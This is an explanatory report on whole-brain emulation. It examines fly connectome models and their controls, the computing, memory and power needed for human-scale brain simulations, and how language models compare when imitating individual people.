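Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the simulated fly "has 91% behavior accuracy with only 4 things": the connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He didn't say what the figure measured, and it does not appear in the technical account the company published two days later. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that the figure was still unexplained (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026)).

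The 91 percent figure is very probably the score from Shiu's 2024 paper. The number is the same, and Andregg's four ingredients are the ones in that model. Eon has not confirmed this. If it is right, 91 percent is the share of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits that were correct, and 95 of the 164 were that activating some type of neuron would not extend the proboscis. The 2024 study didn't use a simulated body, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a real fly's behavior the simulated fly reproduces or how often it moves like one.

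The figure has nevertheless spread. In December, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), on an investor's website, still gave it as the accuracy of the simulated body's walking and grooming.

### A map that includes the nerve cord

Eon had to borrow its walking controllers partly because FlyWire leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners released the finished map of both the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. It has 166,700 neurons and, according to Nexithon Technologies, 124.2 million synaptic connections. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* mentions three companion papers that use the map to study vision, taste and social behavior.

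The map still has gaps, and Nexithon Technologies reports that only 40.1 percent of the connections have a proofread neuron on both sides. If the missing connections were spread evenly, a model like Shiu's could make up for them by raising the value of 0.275, but no single value can correct every circuit if some are less complete than others.

Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of the map to video games and robots. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one that runs all 166,700 neurons with Shiu's settings. It takes 10,000 steps per simulated second and runs faster than real time on a gaming graphics card. A webcam provides its vision. The program adds up the activity of the leg neurons on each side to set the speeds of two motors in a small walking machine, so this setup doesn't test whether the model could coordinate six jointed legs.

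Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and found that most did not show a working path from the senses to movement. A simulated fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and hardly used its vision. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could then produce most of the behavior.

Research models raise the same problem. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller whose connections match those of an adult fly's brain and trained it to move a simulated body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*). If it walks well, the reason may be that fly wiring is good for walking or that training can make many networks walk.

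Sarah Pugliese and colleagues took a more informative approach in 2025. They simulated an earlier map of the nerve cord, without training the model to walk, and looked for command neurons that would make the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. They found one, showed that activating it in real flies drives walking, and traced the rhythm in the model to a circuit of three neurons. A result like this could eventually allow the fly's own wiring to replace Eon's borrowed controllers. John Tuthill, a co-author of the study, says in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most published models have so far predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

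### Predicting activity in fish and mice

A larval zebrafish is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, so a microscope can record most of its brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish responding to nine kinds of visual scene. A model takes a stretch of activity as input and predicts every neuron's activity over the next 32 frames, or about 30 seconds. Its score is the average size of its errors. The training data leaves out one kind of scene, so the benchmark also tests how well a model predicts responses to an unfamiliar one.

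The first models on the benchmark learned from activity but not from wiring. Google Research has since released a preliminary data set, Fish Fire&Wire, with both activity and wiring from a single fish. Researchers can now test directly whether giving a model the wiring reduces its errors. But ZAPBench has only about one frame per second and records calcium, which rises and falls more slowly than voltage, so even a perfect score would not show that a model gets the timing of spikes right.

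The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then mapped a cubic millimeter of the same tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of this activity, an artificial network trained on recordings from several mice to predict each neuron's response from the video and the animal's behavior. The network could adapt to a new mouse with little extra data, and it predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns even though it was trained only on natural videos.

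This model is a simulation, not an emulation, and Wang and colleagues did not build the wiring into it. Instead, they found that the values the model had learned for each neuron helped predict the neuron's type and connections. The study is therefore weak evidence about which biological details a model needs. It is mainly useful as a benchmark, since if a detailed model of the same tissue predicts the responses less well, something is wrong with the detailed model.

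### Controls

The fly videos were misleading because training can make almost any network look capable. Suppose a decoder controls one joint by adding up the activity r of N neurons, each with an adjustable weight c:

$$y(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, r_i(t)$$

If the neurons' activities are independent, N weights can match any N values of y exactly. A 100-millisecond step sampled once per millisecond has 100 values, so a worm's 302 neurons are more than enough, and so are 302 random signals. Walking in a simulated world is harder than copying one step, but the decoders in these projects are also more powerful than a weighted sum.

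Bing Brunton's group made this point with the worm network that walks in a fly's body. In *The digital sphinx*, the worm's wiring stays fixed, and all the learning happens in the artificial networks that connect it to the body. The group suggested that a random network would work just as well but didn't try one. eLife's reviewers asked them to test a random network, shuffle the worm's connections, and replace the worm's brain with something simpler. These tests were worth running because a worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, and the decoder might have been using those rhythms to make the body walk.

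Each control addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the wiring | Any network of the same size would do | Shiu and colleagues |
| Use another animal's wiring | The decoder or the body does the work | *The digital sphinx* |
| Test situations outside the fitting | The model has only learned its examples | Shiu and colleagues (grooming), ZAPBench, Wang and colleagues |
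| Activate or silence neurons in the animal too | The model gets the right output by the wrong route | Shiu and colleagues, Pugliese and colleagues |
| Add or remove one biological detail | The detail makes no difference | Zhao and colleagues in a model, Randi and colleagues in living worms |

Shuffling all the weights is a fairly easy test to pass because it destroys every strong pathway in the brain, so the sugar signal stops reaching MN9, as expected. A harder test would swap connections only among neurons of the same type, or use the map of a second fly. If the model still worked, the details that differ between individuals would not matter for that behavior. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, which describes an earlier fly model, also used shuffling, but compared activity in a resting brain. The shuffled network had seizure-like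 firing under conditions where activity in the network with real wiring stayed stable.

Adding and removing details is the most important control for estimating computation, but researchers have used it least. Someone could start with Shiu's model and add background firing, then gap junctions, then peptides, then dendrites. After each addition, they would refit the model and test it on behavior not used for fitting. If adding dendrites doesn't improve the score, the model probably doesn't need them to reproduce those behaviors. Nobody has yet published such a series for a whole brain.

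### From a fly to a person

The fly results make it more plausible that simple neurons are enough. A whole-brain model with identical point neurons and one fitted number predicted which neurons take part in several reflexes, including some that researchers had misunderstood. Before 2024, it was quite possible that such a model would predict nothing useful. At five operations per step and 10,000 steps a second, updating 166,700 of these neurons takes about 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to 86 billion neurons gives the earlier figure of about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

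That scaling assumes that human neurons need no more detail than fly neurons, but there are reasons to doubt this. The neurons in Shiu's model have about 400 synapses each on average, while a large human pyramidal neuron has nearly 30,000, spread over dendrites that produce their own spikes. Flies are also born with most of what they need. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that their wiring determines much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. A map of one fly's brain is therefore a fair guide to another fly's feeding reflex, but modeling a person's memories would require a map of that person's own brain.

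Errors in modeling single neurons might matter less in larger brains. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that each of a worm's neurons has its own job, so a model has to get every one right, but that neurons in large brains are more interchangeable and behavior depends more on how they connect. Another reader replied that size helps with random errors but not with systematic ones. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes how a person thinks without altering the wiring. Leaving a neuromodulator out of a model would also be a systematic error.

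A fly model's failure is stronger evidence about human brains than its success. If a fly model fails without peptides, a human model probably needs them too, because people have similar signaling and more complicated behavior. If the fly model works without dendrites, human dendrites could still matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals to learn rules for how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behavior, then applying those rules to mammals whose brains are too large to record completely. This could work for properties that neurons share across species, but researchers would have to test the rules again in mice before trusting them in people.

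Fly models have passed tests of feeding, grooming and motion detection, which involve responses lasting seconds at most. None of the whole-brain models can learn, and nobody has tried to recover from an individual fly's wiring something it had learned. Attempting this would be a better guide to human emulation than building another model of a fly walking. Researchers could train some flies to avoid an odor, map their brains, and test whether models built from the maps also avoid it while models of untrained flies do not.

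## From operations to real machines: memory, communication and the largest simulations

A gaming graphics card can simulate every neuron of a fly faster than real time. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one requires splitting the model across thousands of chips. Counts of FLOP/s leave out moving data between those chips and their memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

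### Where each spike has to go

A model with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses has about 1,200 synapses per neuron. At 10 bytes per synapse, it needs 1,000 terabytes of memory, which would fill the memory of roughly 3,500 NVIDIA Rubin chips. If the modelers assign neurons to chips at random, each neuron's targets are spread across about 1,000 chips. Every spike has to reach all of those chips, most of which have only one synapse to update.

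If each neuron fires once a second and each message takes 8 bytes, the traffic is

$$8.6 \times 10^{10}\ \text{spikes per second} \times 1{,}000\ \text{chips} \times 8\ \text{bytes} \approx 7 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes per second}$$

That is 200 gigabytes per second for each chip, about the most its network connection can carry. The deadline is a bigger problem, because a real-time program with one-millisecond steps has to finish each exchange of spikes within a millisecond. If a chip sends 3,500 messages one after another and each takes a microsecond, a step lasts 3.5 milliseconds, however short the messages are.

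In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe how they reduced communication between graphics chips (GPUs) in a model with 86 billion neurons. They put neurons with many connections to each other on the same chip, which cut the heaviest traffic between chips by up to half, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, a later account of the same work. They also sorted the chips into groups and sent messages between groups through relays, which reduced the number of messages to roughly its square root. But the program still had to wait at every step for the slowest chip, and some parts of the brain have far more connections than others.

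### The memory wall

Computers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed at which they move data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply peak FLOP/s by 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110, and bandwidth between chips by 29.

Memory capacity has also lagged behind speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 42,000 times the speed but only 540 times the memory. A faster machine therefore doesn't necessarily have enough memory to simulate a bigger brain.

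The 2025 report's website gives 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes for a human-scale model. The report itself says that its more complex scenario would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, whose first 100,000 chips have about 8,000 terabytes in total. BestHub's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?* gives a much higher figure, roughly 70,000 terabytes, which would allow 70 bytes for each of 10^15 synapses. That seems generous for a model without detailed chemistry, but working programs use more than the five or six bytes needed to store a synapse's strength and sender. IBM's 2009 simulation had 16 bytes of memory per synapse, and a program described below has about 25.

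Some engineers avoid slow transfers to and from separate memory by keeping all the data on the processor. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) applies this approach to spiking networks. The drawback is that each chip can hold only a limited amount of data. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, one of the largest of this kind, holds 44 gigabytes, so a 1,000-terabyte model would need about 23,000 of them.

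### The landmark runs

The table lists some of the largest simulations and two smaller ones with more detailed neurons. Slowdown is the number of seconds the machine took to simulate one second.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | Almost 10^15, not stored | Point | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | 147,456 processors | 643 for each spike per second |
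| Blue Brain column, 2012 | 10,000 | Tens of millions | Compartment | IBM Blue Gene | About 300 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes | 2,481 |
| Cerebellum on K, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | Most of Fugaku | About 32 |
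| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | 15 |

Izhikevich showed that a cluster of 27 processors can run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, though his program took 50 days to simulate one second. At two to four operations per clock cycle, the processors could have done about 10^18 operations in that time. Lu and colleagues' machine could have done eight times as many in the 65 seconds it needed to simulate one second, although their model had only a twentieth of the synapses. Izhikevich's program used some of its operations to regenerate the wiring, but it had few processors to coordinate.

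The IBM team based its model's connections on anatomical data from cats, and press reports described the result as a cat-scale brain. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, called the claim a hoax because the model's neurons were points without branches or ion channels. His own project had simulated one small column of rat cortex, with far fewer neurons in far more detail. Neither model reproduced the behavior of a cat or a rat. The K computer run tested whether simulation software could use an entire supercomputer, and its network had no sensory task.

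The cerebellum model came closer to behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its builders tested it on something the cerebellum does, a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a drifting scene. The model's main output cells varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range of 20 to 100 that researchers have seen in various animals. Falling within that range is a fairly loose test.

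The mouse model on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer is the best evidence of how much computation a detailed, large-scale simulation needs. Fugaku's peak is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so running the model 32 times faster would take about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The human cortex has roughly 1,800 times as many neurons as the model, which raises the estimate to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, somewhat above the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. This estimate doesn't account for human neurons being larger.

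### What the 86-billion-neuron model did

Lu and colleagues built their model from MRI scans of one of the researchers. The scans showed how much gray matter was in each 3-millimeter cube of his brain and roughly which cubes were connected. The program then chose individual connections at random to match the scans. The model may also have only half the reported 47.8 trillion synapses. The later account gives about 1,000 inputs for each of 17 billion neurons and 100 for each of the 69 billion in the cerebellum, a total of 23.9 trillion. Perhaps the team counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor.

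The team adjusted a version of the model with 200 million neurons until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the man's resting brain scans, with an average correlation of 0.93. They then drew the full model's settings from the same distributions.

For a test of perception, the man rated 30 pictures by how pleasant he found them. The team worked out what input would reproduce the recorded activity in his visual cortex, injected that into the model instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The match between simulated and recorded activity was about 0.98 in the region they had fitted and averaged 0.53 across the brain. A separate statistical model, trained on the man's real brain activity, then converted the simulated activity into ratings, which correlated with his own at 0.575.

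This run was the only one in the table that modeled a particular person, and it came closest to reproducing an individual's behavior, but it still fell far short. The model started from the man's own brain responses to each picture, another program produced the rating, and there was no control with shuffled wiring. The model also had no learning or signal delays.

### JUPITER and the runs of 2026

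In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) tested the software behind the macaque run in the table, which was meant for Europe's largest machines. Their largest complete simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. From that run's memory use, they estimated that JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich, could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the same order of magnitude as the human cortex.

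The estimate looks reasonable for memory. Each GPU in their test had 64 gigabytes for 2.5 billion synapses, or 25 bytes per synapse, and JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips have about 23 bytes per synapse for 10^14 synapses. But a model that fits in memory can still run slowly, and the connections in their test were random. Researchers in Jülich were preparing a full-size run in early 2026. That summer, NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* listed the machine's achievements, but the brain project among them was a cell map rather than a simulation, so the cortex-scale figure remains an extrapolation.

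Golosio and colleagues expect that a realistic cortex could run faster than a random network, because most connections are short and a program could treat the long ones separately. They also say that Lu and colleagues' model doesn't store individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe tables that list a sender and a weight for each synapse. If Golosio and colleagues are right about the model, the 86-billion-neuron run is weaker evidence that a machine can hold one person's wiring.

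### The peak speed a real-time run would need

Lu and colleagues' machine had a theoretical peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s. With neurons firing 7 times a second, the peak needed for real time on the same kind of hardware is

$$1.26 \times 10^{17} \times 65 \approx 8.2 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

At 30 spikes a second, the figure is 1.5 × 10^19. This assumes that 65 times as many GPUs would run the model 65 times as fast, which is optimistic because more than 900,000 GPUs would have to exchange spikes every millisecond.

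In theory, the model needs only about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, counting one FLOP per synaptic event and five per neuron per millisecond. The real-time machine's peak would be 10,000 times that. Counting one FLOP for every synapse at every step raises the requirement to 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is still only 1/170 of the peak. The simulated neurons also had four kinds of synaptic current and a source of noise, which would raise both counts several-fold but leave them well below the peak.

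Each GPU could do 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but its measured speed while adding up incoming spikes was only 2 to 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or about 0.03 percent of its peak. Even the most efficient part of the calculation reached less than 2 percent. GPUs are fast when neighboring processors read neighboring data, but the synapses receiving spikes are scattered all over memory.

Lower firing rates wouldn't have shortened the run much. Raising the average from 7 to 30 spikes a second increased the running time only from 65 to 119 seconds. Extrapolating from those figures suggests the machine would have needed about 50 seconds even if no neuron had spiked, mostly for updating neurons and synchronizing the chips.

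Lu and colleagues found that simulating ten times as many synapses per neuron requires about nine times the hardware. At that rate, a real-time run with 480 trillion synapses would need about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Wang and Aimone (2024) observe in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that the original run had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (one that does 10^18 operations per second). They conclude that today's largest computers are in the right range for modeling every synapse, which seems fair for a slow simulation but not for a real-time one. They also point out that studying the many brain disorders that develop over weeks or months would require a simulation much faster than real time.

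### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips put small amounts of memory next to many simple processors and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. The largest such system Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel rates its power use at up to 2,600 watts.

Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain and would draw about 200 kilowatts. But Hala Point has only 111 synapses per neuron. Matching the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 780 to 7,800 Hala Points and 2 to 20 megawatts. That is still little power compared with what GPUs would need, if the simple neuron models best suited to these chips are good enough and messages between thousands of cabinets don't slow the simulation down.

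The savings from event-driven updating shrink as neurons fire more often. A time-driven program reads every synapse in order, which memory does efficiently. An event-driven one jumps around, and fetching a single 8-byte synapse may move a 64-byte block. If r is the number of spikes per second and Δt the length of a step, event-driven updating moves less data only when

$$r \times \Delta t \times \frac{64}{8} < 1$$

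With one-millisecond steps, the break-even point is 125 spikes a second. At one spike a second, the saving is 125-fold rather than the 1,000-fold expected from counting operations, and keeping track of events reduces it further. Wang and Aimone speculate that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses. That would weaken the case for hardware that mainly saves work on synapses, though they also see neuromorphic chips as a possible way to handle that variety.

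### What $1 million buys

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level of detail. For a spiking network, at their printed figure of 10^18 FLOP/s, they estimated 2019 based on supercomputer trends and 2042 based on trends in ordinary computers.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of a leading supercomputer at about $600 million, so $1 million buys a six-hundredth of El Capitan. For AI chips, the table uses a price of $50,000 per Rubin chip, including its share of the server, so $1 million buys 20 chips. The chip price is a rough guess because NVIDIA doesn't publish prices.

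| | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a spiking network, as printed in 2008 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Share of El Capitan, 64-bit | 3 × 10^15 | 9 |
| 20 Rubin chips, 32-bit | 3 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 20 Rubin chips, 16-bit | 8 × 10^16 | 6 |
| 20 Rubin chips, 4-bit | 7 × 10^17 | 6 |

The 2019 date was much too early. Seven years later, $1 million buys less than a hundredth of the required speed at the precision supercomputers use. At 4-bit precision, it buys almost enough, but few modelers would trust a simulation in which membrane voltage can take only 16 values.

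The 2042 date may be about right. If the price of 16-bit arithmetic halves every two and a half years, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s around 2036, and the corrected requirement of 10^19 around 2044. Memory is much further behind. The roadmap estimates that the model needs 8,000 terabytes. The 20 chips hold less than a thousandth of that, and even ordinary server memory, at $10 a gigabyte, would cost $80 million. The roadmap's estimate is high, but 1,000 terabytes would still cost $10 million, not including processors.

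### The largest clusters

Most people who wanted to run a human brain model would probably spend more than $1 million, so the next table compares the roadmap's levels with two AI clusters. The first is Colossus in its original form, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at about 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The second is a hypothetical data center that draws one gigawatt, about as much as the largest now operating. If each Rubin chip takes 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, this data center would have 400,000 chips, 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s and 115,000 terabytes of memory.

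| Level | FLOP/s needed | Original Colossus | One-gigawatt cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^15 | Fast enough | Fast enough |
| 4. Spiking network (corrected) | 10^19 | Fast enough, memory full | Fast enough |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^21 to 10^22 | 10 to 100 times too slow | Fast enough, or 6 times too slow |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 10^5 times too slow | 6,000 times too slow |
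| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 10^6 times too slow | 60,000 times too slow |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^7 times too slow | 600,000 times too slow |
| 9. Their distribution | 10^30 | 10^10 times too slow | 6 × 10^8 times too slow |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^23 times too slow | 6 × 10^21 times too slow |

These comparisons overstate what the clusters can do for a brain model. AI chips reach their 16-bit speeds by multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, which a brain model rarely needs. At 32 bits, without those blocks, the gigawatt cluster reaches only about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Lu and colleagues' hardware would need a peak speed 17 times as high as the roadmap's method gives for their model. At that ratio, 10^15 synapses would require about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the largest cluster would run a spiking network of the whole brain about three times slower than real time. Better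 software might well make up the difference, since few neuroscientists have had machines like this to practice on.

In the talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023), who later founded the fly-simulation company Eon, suggested that computing might be less of a challenge than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough. He divided the requirement into memory, interconnects and processors, and called connectivity a significant challenge. Simulations run since then mostly support his view that connectivity is a bigger concern than processing.

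### The power bill

The cost of one real-time run depends on whether memory or speed determines how many chips are needed. The table assumes Rubin chips with the same price and power draw as before and a four-year life, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| What sets the number of chips | Chips | Megawatts | Electricity per hour | Chips per hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for 10^14 synapses, 10 bytes each | 3,500 | 9 | $700 | $5,000 |
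| Memory for 10^15 synapses, 10 bytes each | 35,000 | 87 | $7,000 | $50,000 |
| Lu and colleagues' run at real time, 32-bit | 63,000 | 160 | $13,000 | $90,000 |

A real-time point-neuron brain would therefore use around 10 to 160 megawatts and cost perhaps $6,000 to $100,000 an hour, mostly for the chips. The brain uses 20 watts, which would cost less than a fifth of a cent an hour at the same electricity price. The first two rows assume that the chips can run the model in real time once it fits in memory, which no simulation of this size has yet done.

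### Scanning and fitting

An AI company could afford these sums, but it would have no scan of a whole human brain from which to build the simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometer resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025. Finishing the scan within a decade would take about 30,000 current electron microscopes working in parallel.

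Correcting the resulting map is also slow. In the largest human sample so far, about a cubic millimeter of cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours fixing the automatic tracing of each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. A recent AI system, PATHFINDER, reportedly speeds up this work 84-fold on high-quality images, which would reduce the total to under two million person-years. Better AI could remove most of the remaining correction work, but the cutting and imaging would still be necessary.

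Fitting the model may be harder still, and nobody has a good estimate of the resources it would take. The 2025 report's hardware figures cover only running a finished emulation. Fitting one also requires finding trillions of settings, but probes in living human brains record from a few hundred neurons at most. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the settings for all neurons of a type in the same small region from one distribution, which is enough to match a low-resolution brain scan but discards the differences between neighboring synapses.

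The Allen Institute, which helped write the 2025 report, said in May 2026 that emulating a human brain was probably a few decades away and would need something like an entire data center. It added that even with vastly more computing power, the emulation could have gaps, because scientists would have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

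## Matching behavior without modeling the brain

Emulating a person's brain requires a scan that nobody can make yet, but reproducing only the person's observable behavior might not. Companies already train language models on the writing of huge numbers of people, and these models can attempt to imitate one person from a short description. Running the imitation takes very little computation compared with most estimates for simulating a brain, but so far the imitations only partly resemble the person.

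### What a language model takes to run

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, every active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses for that token) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

$$\text{FLOP/s} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}$$

Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model that anyone can download, has 27 billion parameters. Assuming that it uses all of them for every token, talking at 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, takes

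$$2 \times 2.7 \times 10^{10} \times 3.3 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

That is more than 5,000 times less than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and about 50 million times less than the corrected roadmap figure for a spiking network.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the table includes a faster rate. Companies don't publish the sizes of the leading models, so the last column is only a guess at the size of a very large model.

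| | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | A trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, 3.3 tokens per second | 2 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Reasoning, 100 tokens per second | 5 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |

The formula leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which is small for a few thousand words but can be large for a whole book.

Memory is much less of a problem for a language model than for a brain emulation. A point-neuron emulation needs thousands of Rubin chips just to store its synapses, while the Qwen model, at 16 bits per parameter, fills 54 gigabytes, less than a fifth of one chip's memory. Reading all of it once per token takes about 3 milliseconds, so the chip could produce over 300 tokens a second in a single conversation.

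### Drexler's comparison

The engineer Eric Drexler made an earlier form of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He compared the computing needs of AI systems that did narrow tasks, such as recognizing images or speech, with the share of the brain that people seem to use for similar tasks. If a speech recognizer needed 10^10 FLOP/s, for example, and people used a thousandth of the brain to recognize speech, the whole brain would correspond to 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

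The weak point was the assumed share of the brain, which is as much a guess here as in Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex. The AI systems of 2019 could also do only a few of the things people do, and nobody could be sure the rest would need as little computation.

AI performance in 2026 strengthens the argument because a single model now does many jobs, including writing long programs and solving research problems in mathematics. For those jobs, nobody has to guess what share of the brain is involved. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could run a model with a trillion active parameters and produce 1.8 million tokens in an hour, more text than a dozen novels. Writing a program from a description within an hour, one of Carlsmith's sample tasks, probably needs well under that much computation.

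The evidence still mostly concerns work done at a keyboard. It doesn't cover moving a body through a crowded kitchen or learning a trade over several years. Some of the hardest results may require many parallel attempts, which multiplies the computation.

### Training takes far more than running

Carlsmith warned that running an AI system takes less computation than training it. Labeling a picture with the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10^10 FLOP, but training the classifier took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

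For language models, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2, because the program also has to work out how to change every parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version, that gives

$$6 \times 7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} \approx 6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| What Llama 3.1 70B does | FLOP |
|---|---|
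| Produce one token | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Read a two-hour interview | 10^15 |
| Talk without stopping for a year | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| Retrain slightly on psychology experiments (described below) | At most 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Learn from its original training text | 6 × 10^24 |

Llama would have to generate text at the speed of speech for about 400,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. A brain that did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, a sixth of the computation used to train Llama.

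However, the developer trains the model only once. Imitating another person then takes a new description and a fraction of a second on a large machine, whereas emulating them would require scanning their brain.

### Why a cheap match isn't guaranteed

A model that needs little computation for most tasks could still need a great deal for a few, if Christiano is right that the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible for some demanding tasks. His reasons are in Open Philanthropy's published notes on his conversations with Carlsmith.

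He compares the brain to a 1960s computer. Programmers have since found much better ways to do many of that computer's tasks, but its methods for sorting lists were probably near the best possible. A machine with far less computing power could outperform it at other tasks and still sort more slowly.

His other example is finding values that make a logical formula true. With 50 yes-or-no variables, there are 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. For many formulas, clever methods skip nearly all of them. But according to Christiano, most computer scientists think that for some formulas, no method does much better than trying every combination. A method that looks crude can therefore be nearly optimal on certain inputs. The brain does so many tasks, on such varied inputs, that he thinks its methods are probably nearly optimal in some cases.

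Christiano uses "close to the most efficient" to mean within a factor of ten or a hundred. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine would then need at least 10^13 FLOP/s to match it at everything, about fifty times what the Qwen model uses to talk. He doesn't say which task would need that much computation. Seeing and moving seem likelier candidates than conversation, since evolution has had much longer to improve them. An observer who only exchanges messages with the model might never test that task.

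### Interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy particular people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, covering their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

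The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of backgrounds and attitudes. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the participants took it again two weeks later. The simulations matched 69 percent of a person's answers, while the participants repeated 81 percent of their own. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline figure of 85 percent.

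A revised version of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes a baseline that makes the headline result less impressive. Always giving the most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time, which would score 75 percent on the same scale. The last column below instead shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes.

| Method | Answers matched | Share of the gap closed |
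|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude, given demographics only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Claude, given interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, retrained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

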